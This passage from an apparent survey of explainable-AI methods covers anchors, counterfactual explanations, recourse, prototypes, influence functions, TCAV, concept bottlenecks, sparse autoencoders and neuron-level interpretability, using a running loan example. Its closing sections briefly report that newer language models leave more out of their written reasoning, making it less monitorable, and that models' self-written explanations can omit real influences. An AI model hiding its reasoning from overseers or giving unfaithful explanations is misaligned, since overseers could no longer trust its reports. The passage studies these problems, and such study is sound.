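Partial dependence plots are a narrower kind of global explanation. Software sets one feature to the same value in every row of a dataset, runs the model, averages the outputs, and repeats this for other values. The lender's average output is 0 with high debt and 0.5 with low debt, and the plot for income has the same two values. A model that added half a point for each test passed and then subtracted a quarter point from the total would produce identical plots, so the plots don't show that approval requires passing both tests.

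ICE plots, which draw a separate line for each applicant, do reveal it. As debt falls, the line for someone with steady income jumps from 0 to 1, and the line for someone without it stays at 0. Both kinds of plot can mislead when features are correlated. Setting everyone's age to 20, for instance, creates 20-year-old pensioners, and the curve then includes predictions for people who don't exist.

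### Rules that settle one prediction

An anchor is a rule that fits the case being explained and almost guarantees the same prediction whatever the other features are. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced the method in *Anchors* (2018), partly because their earlier method, LIME, does not show where its scores stop applying. LIME's scores for a review that calls a film "not bad" might suggest that "not" is a positive word in general. The anchor for that review is the pair "not" and "bad", so it applies only to texts that contain both words.

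Two numbers describe a rule $A$ for an input $x$. Both depend on a distribution $D$ of altered versions $z$ of that input:

$$\text{precision}(A)=P\bigl(f(z)=f(x)\mid z \text{ satisfies } A\bigr),\qquad \text{coverage}(A)=P\bigl(z \text{ satisfies } A\bigr).$$

The lender's rule "high debt, so rejected" has a precision of 1 and a coverage of one half. Its precision is 1 because the model rejects everyone with high debt. Ribeiro and colleagues require a precision of at least 0.95 and prefer the rule with the widest coverage among those that qualify.

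The search starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. For the applicant with steady income and high debt, the empty rule has precision 0.75, since the lender rejects three kinds of applicant out of four. Adding "steady income" lowers the precision to 0.5. Adding "high debt" instead raises it to 1, and the search can stop. With a real model, the algorithm has to estimate precision by running the model on samples. It concentrates on the rule that looks best and its closest competitor, and stops sampling when it can tell them apart with enough confidence. It keeps the ten best rules at each step so that one poor early choice doesn't spoil the result. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the default code for text looks for the shortest rule instead of the one that covers the most, on the grounds that short rules tend to cover more.

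Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on three tabular datasets and three types of model by applying each rule mechanically to new cases. The rules correctly predicted the model's output 93% to 99.7% of the time, compared with 66% to 81% for LIME explanations applied to every case regardless of distance. But the average anchor applied to only 29% of cases for one loan model, and to 1.1% for a neural network predicting whether released prisoners would be rearrested. A well-chosen set of anchors can cover more cases than a single one. For another model of rearrest, ten anchors selected to overlap as little as possible covered about half of the cases.

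Anchors do worst near a decision boundary, where almost any change alters the prediction. In one example, a model gave a man a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000, and his anchor needed nine conditions, including his age range, race, occupation and marital status, which made it little more than a description of him. Ribeiro and colleagues think LIME may be preferable in these cases, although readers could still apply its scores too widely. They also accept that two anchors with opposite predictions can occasionally fit the same person, and suggest raising the precision threshold if that happens. The Alan Turing Institute adds that anchors require dividing continuous features into bands, which can create arbitrary thresholds.

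Precision also depends on which altered inputs the algorithm tries. For photographs, Ribeiro and colleagues kept some patches and superimposed a different picture on the rest. A network still classified images as a beagle when the dog's face was underwater or on a human body. This is informative about the network, but precision over such images may differ from precision over real photographs. *GANchors* (2019) uses a generative model to produce the altered images, which is meant to reduce this problem.

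This sampling takes time. The examples in the original paper took seconds to minutes, but *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) reports that one explanation can take several hours in some settings, and that repeated calls to a commercial language model cost money. Its method stores broad, unfinished rules from earlier cases. For a similar new case, it swaps in the matching features (an anchor on "best" in one film review might become one on "nice" in another text) and adds conditions until the rule is precise enough. Applied to Llama 3 (8B), a small language model, it was 8.74 times as fast as the original method.

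An anchor gives a sufficient reason for a decision, but removing that reason may not reverse the decision. For the applicant who fails both tests, "high debt" and "no steady income" are equally good anchors. If shown only "high debt", the applicant would rightly conclude that a better job alone won't help, but could clear the debt and still be rejected.

### Finding the nearest application that succeeds

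Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations for people affected by automated decisions, who may want to understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. None of these aims, they argue, requires explaining the model's internal logic. Given an input $x$ and a desired output $y'$, their method looks for an altered input $x'$ by solving

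$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x').$$

The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises distance from the original input. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two. The algorithm solves for $x'$, raises $\lambda$, and repeats until the output is close enough to the target.

For the lender, let $y'=1$ (approve) and let $d$ be the number of features changed. The totals for the two applicants from the earlier example are:

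| Proposed application | For the applicant with steady income and high debt | For the applicant who fails both tests |
|---|---|---|
| No steady income, high debt | λ + 1 | λ |
| Steady income, high debt | λ | λ + 1 |
| No steady income, low debt | λ + 2 | λ + 1 |
| Steady income, low debt | 1 | 2 |

When $\lambda$ is small, the counterfactual method proposes no change. Once $\lambda$ passes 1, it proposes "low debt" to the applicant with steady income. Once $\lambda$ passes 2, it proposes "steady income and low debt" to the other applicant. Shapley values could not distinguish this lender's model from one that adds 0.25 to a credit score for each test passed, but the counterfactual shows that the other applicant has to change both income and debt.

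Computing the table required only the model's outputs, but Wachter and colleagues' method follows gradients, so it needs a model whose output changes smoothly. The lender's yes-or-no output has no gradient to follow, and no single change improves the result for the applicant who fails both tests. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2020) describes methods that avoid gradients, including genetic algorithms, which need only the model's outputs, and integer programming, which can guarantee the nearest counterfactual but usually needs full access to the model. Finding the nearest counterfactual is NP-hard for neural networks and for sums of decision trees, so most methods only approximate it.

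The result also depends heavily on how one measures distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their previous grade average, entrance-exam score and race, then asked what changes would bring each prediction to the class average. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. Under ordinary squared distance, with race unchanged, this student needed a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4. Grades vary much less than exam scores, but squared distance counts a one-point change in either equally. When the distance was adjusted for each feature's spread, the student needed a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1.

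Wachter and colleagues suggest, as a general starting point, adding up the absolute changes, each divided by the feature's median absolute deviation (its typical distance from the median). Counterfactuals found this way tend to change only a few features, which makes them easier to state. In the law-school example, the counterfactuals for both of the black students shown changed their race to white, so the network's predictions depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged would not prove that the predictions ignore race, because it describes only one way to reach a different result.

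A counterfactual also assumes that everything it leaves out stays the same. "Low debt" works for the first applicant only because that person already has steady income. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) proves that no method can always return an answer, mention only things that would have to change, and guarantee the new outcome for anyone who meets the stated conditions. In the lender example, "low debt" mentions only what the applicant would have to change, but other people with low debt still get rejected. Adding "steady income" guarantees approval but includes something the applicant already has. The paper finds that nearly all existing methods produce local explanations, which are sufficient for the individual case. It also defines global counterfactuals, which identify what every member of a class has in common. Approved applicants all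 have steady income and low debt, but rejected applicants share no single fact, so rejection has no explanation of this kind.

### From a better profile to a possible action

Algorithmic recourse covers both contrastive explanations, which describe a profile that would have succeeded, and consequential recommendations, which describe actions that would lead to one. Karimi and colleagues draw this distinction, and *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) keeps it. For example, "You would have been approved with low debt" is a contrastive explanation, since it describes a successful applicant but not how to become one. The distinction matters in practice because recommendations need much more information.

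Part of that information concerns what a person can change. Karimi and colleagues class a bank balance as actionable, a credit score as changeable only by changing other things, and a birthplace as fixed. A counterfactual can be plausible even if nobody can act on it. For example, a doctoral student refused a visa might learn that a similar student from another country would have got one, and such a student may well exist. A programmer can add restrictions to the search for counterfactuals, such as that age may only increase. Effort is harder to quantify. One proposal measures changes in percentiles and treats a move from the 90th to the 95th as more effort than a move from the 50th to the 55th.

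The remaining information is causal, because one action can change several features. Suppose the applicant with steady income clears the debt by selling the van used for work. Debt falls, but so does income, and the lender rejects the new application. For the applicant who fails both tests, causation might help. A steady job could pay off the debt over time, so a single action would achieve both changes. The nearest profile and the easiest route to approval are therefore different problems. In the notation of Karimi and colleagues, the second is

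$$\arg\min_{a}\;\text{cost}(a;x)\quad\text{such that}\quad h\bigl(x^{\text{SCF}}(a;x)\bigr)\neq h(x),$$

where $h$ is the model, $a$ is a set of actions, and $x^{\text{SCF}}(a;x)$ is the profile that results once the effects of those actions have spread to the other features.

Calculating that profile requires a causal model of the applicant's circumstances, and nobody can recover one from observational data alone. This probably explains why the vast majority of the 50-odd papers that Karimi and colleagues tabulated offered explanations instead of recommendations. Without complete causal knowledge, advice can at best succeed with high probability. One compromise is to search a compressed representation learned from data, in which related features tend to move together. *Discovering Sparse Counterfactual Factors via Latent Adjustment for Survey-based Community Intervention* (2026) cites work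 in which this made recommendations more feasible and more consistent with causal relationships. But predictions based on learned correlations can still be wrong about what happens when somebody acts.

### Several correct answers for one case

The two-test lender has only one successful profile, but most models have many. Under the model that adds 0.25 for each test passed, an applicant who fails both and wants a score of 0.25 could either find steady work or reduce debt. Both answers are correct and equally close to the applicant's current profile. The more useful one depends on the applicant, and a company that gives only one can choose the answer that reflects best on itself. Karimi and colleagues suggest that preventing this may require a regulator who can audit companies at random.

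The usual technical reply is to offer several varied counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues got variety by starting the search from different random points. Later methods reward differences between counterfactuals or forbid a new one from repeating earlier changes. Offering several helps applicants but reveals more about the model. If a counterfactual is the nearest successful application, any application closer to the original must also be rejected. A competitor with enough counterfactuals could reconstruct the decision boundary, and an applicant could infer from just one that a friend with a similar profile must have been rejected too. Karimi and colleagues note that a rule requiring a minimum number of varied counterfactuals would conflict with security.

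When there are more than two possible outcomes, the method also has to identify which alternative the person had in mind. Someone offered a loan at a high interest rate might have expected a lower rate or a refusal. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025) discusses asking the user what they expected, which is the simplest solution, and predicting it from a model of what the user knows.

### Unrealistic counterfactuals and generated images

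Counterfactual explanations look for the smallest change that alters a prediction. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that researchers use the same method to construct adversarial examples, which are inputs modified almost imperceptibly to fool a classifier. Shifting thousands of pixels very slightly may change an image's label without showing a person anything, and they concluded in 2017 that counterfactuals for images would be unreliable until researchers could better characterise what real images look like.

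Generative models now offer a way to do that. *DocVCE* (Saifullah, Agne and colleagues, 2025) explains classifiers of scanned documents, where a heatmap can mark a region but can't show whether its font, formatting or layout mattered. It uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. The model starts from a noisy version of the original document, and each step moves the image towards the desired class while keeping it close to the original. A refinement stage then restores the patches that didn't have to change to produce the new label, and a difference map marks the changes that remain. In tests on three datasets and three classifiers, the images were closer to the originals, more realistic and more often successful in changing the label than those from an earlier diffusion method.

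Following the classifier's gradients in this way still tended to produce adversarial examples, so Saifullah and colleagues discard the gradients that point in a very different direction from those of a second classifier implicit in the diffusion model. This makes the images more meaningful but the explanations less faithful, because an adversarial example does change the model's answer and is therefore a true counterfactual. Filtering out such examples may hide a weakness that a developer would want to know about, so the filter is easier to justify in explanations for the public than in debugging.

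### Advice that expires when the model changes

Minimising distance tends to put a counterfactual just across the decision boundary, where a small movement of the boundary can invalidate it. In *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024) give the example of a rejected applicant who earns £50,000 and learns that £55,000 would have been enough. By the time the applicant earns that much, the lender may have retrained the model on new data, moving the threshold to £56,000. Researchers measure the problem by generating counterfactuals, retraining the model, and counting how many still work.

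An explanation describes the old model, and *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles* (2022) argues that whether it should survive a change to that model depends on how drastic the change is. Old advice should lapse if the economy has collapsed, but it should survive retraining on similar data, which is routine and which applicants cannot anticipate. No method can guarantee that a counterfactual will survive every possible change. *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (2024) instead requires it to survive with at least a chosen probability when someone retrains the model within specified limits.

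Most remedies move the counterfactual further from the decision boundary. The simplest requires the new application to get a high score from the model. That may not be enough for complex models, so some methods also require high and steady scores for similar applications. Others search for the most damaging change to the model and choose a counterfactual that remains valid after it. *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) suggests that plausible counterfactuals, which stay close to real data, may also be more durable. But safer counterfactuals tend to require larger changes. The applicant might have to earn £60,000 when £55,000 would be enough for the current model.

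Jiang and colleagues list 18 methods for generating counterfactuals that stay valid when the model changes, eight of which come with some formal guarantee. None of the 18 includes causal constraints, so even a guaranteed counterfactual could fail if clearing the debt makes the applicant lose their income. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes newer work on the guarantees, including methods that compute regions of valid counterfactuals instead of single points. A lender could also solve the problem of model changes for its own applicants by promising to honour its advice for a fixed period, whatever the new model predicts.

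## Examples, training data, concepts and model internals

Running the lender's model on invented applications shows how it would treat them, but not which past loans led it to reject someone, or whether a network that reads scanned payslips has any internal representation of "steady income". Answering those questions requires access to the training data, the model's internals, or both, and outsiders rarely have either.

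### Prototypes, criticisms and similar cases

A prototype is a typical case from a dataset, and a criticism is a case that the prototypes represent badly. *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) introduced MMD-critic, a method that selects both. The selected cases give a global description of a whole dataset or, if an auditor supplies only the applicants whom the model rejected, of the model's rejections. The second use requires some data and the model's outputs, but not its internals.

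The method looks for a short list of prototypes whose distribution resembles that of the data. For $n$ cases $x$, $m$ prototypes $z$ and a similarity function $k$, it tries to make this quantity small:

$$\text{MMD}^2=\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}k(z_i,z_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(z_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,x_j).$$

The first term raises the total when prototypes resemble each other, the second lowers it when they resemble the data, and the third depends only on the data. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) describes the search, which starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds the case that lowers the total most.

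Suppose the lender has rejected twenty people. Nine had steady income and high debt, seven had high debt and no steady income, and four had low debt and no steady income. Two people have a similarity of 1 if they are of the same kind and 0 otherwise. The first prototype is someone with steady income and high debt, because that gives the lowest total, 0.465, against 0.665 and 0.965 for the other two kinds. The second is someone with high debt and no steady income, which brings the total down to 0.065. Both prototypes have high debt, so a reader could easily conclude that the lender rejects people for debt alone.

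Criticisms are examples of cases that the prototypes underrepresent. To choose them, the method compares how common each kind of case is in the data and among the prototypes, and looks for the largest gap. People with low debt and no steady income make up 20% of the data and none of the prototypes, so one such person becomes the criticism. *SAMOSA* (2025) reports that participants in Kim and colleagues' pilot study classified cases most accurately when they saw prototypes and criticisms together.

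The reader still has to work out what the examples have in common. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) applies MMD-critic to CIFAR, a collection of small photographs, and finds many planes on white backgrounds among the criticisms. It concludes that most planes in the collection are in the sky. This conclusion is about the photographs, and a classifier trained on them may or may not rely on the sky. Changing the background and running the classifier again would show whether it does.

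The simplest example-based explanation of a single decision is a list of the most similar past cases and their outcomes. Which cases appear depends on how similarity is measured. Applicants can be compared by income and debt, which requires only the data. They can also be compared by their activations in one of a network's layers, which requires access to that layer but shows which applicants the network represents similarly. With either measure, finding a similar applicant who was also rejected shows that the decision was consistent, but not which of their shared features mattered.

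### Networks built around prototypes

Some networks use prototypes to make the prediction, so the explanation comes with the model. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, survey 53 papers on these part-prototype models, which began with ProtoPNet in 2019. ProtoPNet divides an image into a grid and represents each cell as a vector. It compares every cell with every learned prototype, such as a particular bird's beak. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) gives the similarity as

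$$\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon},$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two vectors and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. With $\epsilon=0.0001$, an exact match scores 9.2 and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.69. ProtoPNet keeps each prototype's best score anywhere in the image, and a linear layer turns these scores into a score for each class. During training, the algorithm replaces each prototype with the closest patch from a training image, so that there is something to display.

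The patches show what the model treats as similar to a given part of the picture. They explain single predictions, and the full set of prototypes and weights describes the whole model. But the model compares internal vectors, so a match does not reveal whether colour, shape or texture produced it. In one example that Elhadri and colleagues reproduce, a related model gave similarity scores of 0.960 to 0.993 to pairs of patches that may look quite different to people. The highlighted region can also differ from the region that drives the score, and retraining the model can produce different prototypes. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) adds that several prototypes tend to converge on the most useful region of the object, because the pressure to classify accurately outweighs the penalties meant to keep them apart.

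Even a correct display of prototypes can be incomplete. ProtoPNet shows the prototypes with the highest scores, but *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) points out that less active ones may be needed to justify the decision. Suppose an image scores 8 on one prototype of class A and 5 on each of two prototypes of class B, with equal weights. Class B wins by 10 to 8, but a display of only the top prototype would show one from class A. The paper instead computes explanations that are guaranteed to be sufficient for the prediction, though these will usually be longer.

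Other remedies include showing several patches for each prototype, separating colour from shape and texture, and sharing prototypes between classes to reduce their number. Having a language model describe each patch is less convincing. Elhadri and colleagues warn that the language model may describe different features of the patch from those the classifier used.

An advantage of visible prototypes is that people can spot bad ones. A model trained to tell benign from malignant skin lesions learned a prototype for the coloured patches that appeared only in photographs of benign lesions. A developer who sees that prototype can remove it. A system called ProtoPDebug lets users flag such prototypes and then trains the model to avoid them. Still, Elhadri and colleagues found no work in their collection that addressed the problems they list under safety and practical use.

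### Which old loans shaped a decision

Training-data attribution scores training cases instead of input features. An old loan's score is usually defined as how much the result for a given applicant changes when the model is retrained without that loan. This leave-one-out score is local because it links one training case to one prediction. Calculating it exactly for 100,000 loans would mean training 100,000 models.

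Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought to modern machine learning in 2017, estimate the score without retraining. Let $L(z,\theta)$ be the error on case $z$ of a model with parameters $\theta$, and let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimise the average error over $n$ training cases. The gradient $\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$ measures how strongly case $z$ pulls on the parameters. The Hessian $H$, a matrix of second derivatives, measures how sharply the average error curves, and so how far a given pull moves the minimum. Deleting $z$ changes the error on a new case $z'$ by approximately

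$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z',\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

A positive result means that the model would do worse on $z'$ without the training case.

A model with one parameter illustrates how accurate the approximation can be. Suppose the model estimates the default rate as the average of past outcomes. If 25 of 100 loans defaulted, deleting one default lowers the estimate from 0.25 to 24/99, a fall of 0.0076. The approximation, applied to the parameter, gives 0.0075. With only four loans, one of which defaulted, deleting the default lowers the estimate by 0.25, but the approximation gives 0.19. The method works best when each case has little effect. It can also fail for groups of cases. Deleting all 25 defaults from the larger dataset would lower the estimate by 0.25, but the 25 separate approximations add up to only 0.19.

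Deep networks break most of the assumptions in the derivation. The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum where the error curves upwards in every direction. Training a deep network usually stops before that, and in some directions the error is flat or curves downwards. The inverse of $H$ may then not exist, or it may turn a tiny gradient into an enormous score. Software commonly adds a constant to the curvature, which makes the calculation possible but changes what it estimates. The Hessian of a network with a million parameters also has a trillion entries, so software can only approximate it. The definition becomes unreliable too, because retraining a network on the same data from a different random starting point can change a prediction by more than deleting one loan would.

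Scoring training examples one at a time can also miss the influence of a group, even with exact retraining. If forty nearly identical loans led the model to reject people with high debt, deleting any one of them would leave 39, and the model would still reject those people. Each loan would score close to zero, although together the forty explain the decision.

Some newer methods therefore train many models on random subsets of the data and estimate each case's average effect, which reduces the noise but takes much more computation. TracIn compares the gradients of the training case and the new case at several points saved during training. It doesn't use the Hessian, but it doesn't estimate the leave-one-out score either. An auditor can check any of these methods by deleting the highest-scoring loans together, retraining, and seeing whether the decision changes. All of this requires the training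 data and usually the model's parameters, so in practice the lender would have to do it or give a regulator access.

*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* calls influence functions a variant for building prototypes. This is as misleading as Vilone and Longo's decision to list them among feature scores, because a prototype is a typical case, while an influential case may be very unusual. For example, a loan recorded as a default by mistake could have a large influence because nothing else in the data resembles it.

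### Testing for a concept with TCAV

For the model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, these methods help only if the viewer notices the tone. TCAV, which several of the 2021 surveys include, tests for the tone directly. It is global, giving one number for each combination of class, concept and network layer. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the main calculation.

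The user collects sepia photographs and a set of other photographs for contrast. TCAV records the chosen layer's activations for both sets and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The classifier's coefficients form a vector $v$ that points from "not sepia" towards "sepia". For each photograph in the class "retro", TCAV calculates the gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's activations and takes its dot product with $v$. This gives a directional derivative, which is positive if a small step towards "sepia" would raise the score for "retro". TCAV reports the share of "retro" photographs for which the derivative is positive.

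Suppose the layer has just two units and $v=(0.6,\,0.8)$. Four photographs might give these made-up results:

| Photograph | Gradient of the "retro" score | Directional derivative | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 | Yes |
| 2 | (3, −2) | 1.8 − 1.6 = 0.2 | Yes |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 | Yes |
| 4 | (1, −1) | 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 | No |

The TCAV score is 3 out of 4, or 0.75. The second photograph counts as much as the first, although its derivative is a tenth of the size, so the score measures how consistent the effect is, not how large.

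The last step is to repeat the calculation with random collections of photographs in place of the sepia ones. A sepia score of 0.75 is evidence that the tone matters if these random "concepts" score between 0.4 and 0.6, but not if they score anywhere from 0.05 to 0.95. The range can be wide because when the gradients for a class all point in nearly the same direction, almost any vector gives a score close to 0 or 1. TCAV also repeats the sepia calculation with different contrast photographs and uses a statistical test to compare the sepia scores with the random ones.

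TCAV needs access to the network's internals but not its training data. It cannot discover a concept that nobody thought to test, and its results depend heavily on the examples chosen to represent the concept. If most of the sepia photographs show people in old-fashioned clothes, $v$ will partly represent clothes. Bjøru and colleagues note that some concepts are not linearly separable, so a linear classifier will miss them. Non-linear classifiers can help, and unsupervised methods can find directions that are important to the model's predictions, though people may not be able to interpret them.

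Bjøru and colleagues propose a causal measure instead, the probability of sufficiency:

$$P\bigl(\hat y_{\text{do}(c=1)}=1\mid c=0,\ \hat y=0\bigr).$$

Here $c$ is the concept and $\hat y$ is the model's output. Among photographs that are not sepia and not labelled retro, this is the chance that making one sepia would change its label. Estimating it requires a way to alter the concept in an image and a causal model of what else would change with it. Adding a sepia tone is easy, but making a face look older also affects hair and skin. Bjøru and colleagues demonstrated the method on classifiers of celebrity photographs. They stress that the explanations hold only under the assumptions used to produce them, so a wrong causal model would give wrong explanations.

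### Concept bottlenecks and leaked information

A concept bottleneck model first estimates concepts and then predicts from them. If the lender's network read scanned documents, the first stage would estimate "steady income" and "low debt", and the second would decide from those two estimates alone. The concepts explain each decision, and a simple enough second stage also shows how the model combines them. A loan officer can also correct a wrong estimate and see whether the decision changes. Building such a model requires control over training and usually people to label the concepts in the training data. The survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues predates the current form of the design, which appeared in 2020.

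The weakness is that the estimates, usually numbers between 0 and 1, can encode information beyond the concept. Suppose the first stage gives "steady income" a value of 0.99 for applicants from one district and 0.91 for equally well-paid applicants from another. A loan officer would read both as "yes". But the second stage could approve values above 0.95 and reject the rest, and its decisions would then depend on the district, which appears nowhere in the explanation. Training can produce this unintentionally, because the overall result improves when the first stage's outputs help the second stage predict.

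Rounding the estimates to 0 or 1 would close this gap, since both applicants would get a 1. If the two stages are trained separately, training no longer rewards the first for passing on extra information. Both remedies can reduce accuracy, particularly if the chosen concepts leave out something relevant. Adding a separate, openly labelled channel for whatever the concepts miss preserves accuracy but leaves part of the decision unexplained. An auditor could look for leakage by comparing applicants whose rounded concepts are identical. If the model gives them different results, the concepts as people read them do not explain its decisions.

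### Sparse autoencoders and circuits

In the concept methods above, a person usually supplies the concepts. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for concepts inside a trained network instead. These became a standard tool for language models in 2023, after the main classification surveys had appeared. Ali and colleagues, for example, reviewed articles only up to October 2022.

The starting point is a suspicion about neurons, the individual units in a network's layers. Researchers had found neurons that responded to apparently unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores several concepts in each. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this. Goodfire's *understanding and steering llama 3* describes it as a small two-layer network with a penalty that favours sparsity in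 the hidden layer. It receives a layer's activations $x$ and learns to reproduce them:

$$f=\max(0,\,W_1x+b_1),\qquad \hat x=W_2f+b_2,$$

while keeping both the error $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$ and the total size of $f$ small. The entries of $f$, called features, usually outnumber the neurons, so that 512 neurons might yield more than 4,000 features, but only a few are active at once. People or other models then label each feature by looking at the text that activates it.

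Circuit analysis traces how such units affect one another on the way to an output. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) replaces parts of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce what a component does to its input. In the part of the network that selects which earlier words to use, only about 10 to 20 features are typically active for each token (a word or part of one). With every component replaced, a researcher can follow the features that lead to a particular behaviour. In the lender's case, this could show whether the network activated something like "high debt" before rejecting an application.

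A feature's label applies to the whole model, while a circuit usually explains one output or one type of output. Both require access to the model's internals, and both describe a substitute for the original network, as a surrogate tree does, which can be inaccurate. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders then available usually made a model predict only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing circuits means inserting several autoencoders at once, which can make predictions even worse. The usual summary measures also don't reliably show whether a feature reflects something the network learned, so researchers recommend comparing results with those from networks with random weights.

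### The case for single neurons

Several researchers have argued that this detour is often unnecessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do, and traced circuits through neurons directly. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), arguing that researchers, including himself, had misread the original evidence for superposition.

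Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He thinks many apparent mixtures come from a neuron's original role branching out. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls the audits preliminary and says the percentage depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single thing. The definition matters because a critic could call the "do it yourself" neuron mixed, while Cammarata would call it clean.

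Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea on a different Qwen model, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, or "experts". Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Given written descriptions of neurons, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. This was a fairly easy test because the comparison was with random text, and a neuron for Colorado has little to do with most passages. Predicting activations token by token was harder. Replacing a switched-off neuron's activations with predicted ones repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have unrelated roles.

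Judging a neuron by its outputs instead of its inputs can also change what it appears to represent. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron that activates for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the author of the fourth Gospel. These subjects are unrelated, but the neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

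Even if each neuron were readable, an explanation might contain too many neurons to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token to keep their error from rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Nobody could read 286,000 labels to understand one word of output. Explaining a single behaviour, as circuit analysis does, should require far fewer neurons. The study does not test Cammarata's 90% figure, but inneratom-ai plans to do so next.

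The argument also applies only to a language model's MLP neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects little superposition there but some in the residual stream, the running set of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. If so, sparse autoencoders may still be useful for the residual stream.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had undergone extra training. These results suggest that neurons are most useful when nobody has labelled data for the behaviour.

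Two of the laboratories most associated with this research have scaled back their aim of explaining models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Lewis Smith and seven colleagues posted in December 2025, describes Google DeepMind's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it can measure progress. Lindsey (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team there now concentrates on detecting and investigating unwanted behaviour. A developer who wants to know why a model attempted something forbidden may need to understand only a small part of its workings.

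### Explanations that a language model writes

The easiest explanation to get from a language model is the one it writes, because asking for it requires no access to the model's internals. This explanation is local, and the way a model generates text does not ensure that the explanation matches the computation behind the decision.

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer has a stronger case for being faithful, because the model can use that text while producing the answer, though it may not need to. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, a recent Anthropic model, is much more capable than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning readers are less able to use it to catch problems. Both results suggest that newer models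 can leave more out of their written reasoning, but neither measures how often the written reasons are false.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, offer a possible reason. Their technique finds the concepts a model is ready to put into words at a given moment. These concepts formed a limited set that the model could report and use in flexible reasoning, while much more processing took place outside it. An explanation could therefore describe the reportable part accurately and still omit other influences on the decision. The technique also revealed internal reasoning that did not appear in the model's output, so information missing from an explanation may still have been available to the model.

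A lender can test some of these explanations without special tools. If the model writes that it rejected an application because of debt, the lender can lower the debt, change nothing else, and run the application again. The lender can also submit two applications that differ only in the applicant's postcode. If the decisions differ and the explanation mentions only debt, it has left out a factor that affected the decision. These tests can show that an explanation is false, but passing them doesn't prove it true, because the tester has to guess which omitted factor to vary. Methods that inspect the model's internals can suggest factors to test. For example, if a feature for the applicant's nationality is active whenever the model rejects someone, the lender can try varying nationality.

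## What proofs and automated tests show

Researchers can learn a lot about an explanation method without testing it on people. They can prove that its output is not enough to answer certain questions, or alter a model or its inputs and check whether the explanation responds as it should. Most of this work concerns feature attribution, so it gives stronger reasons to doubt SHAP than to trust any particular alternative.

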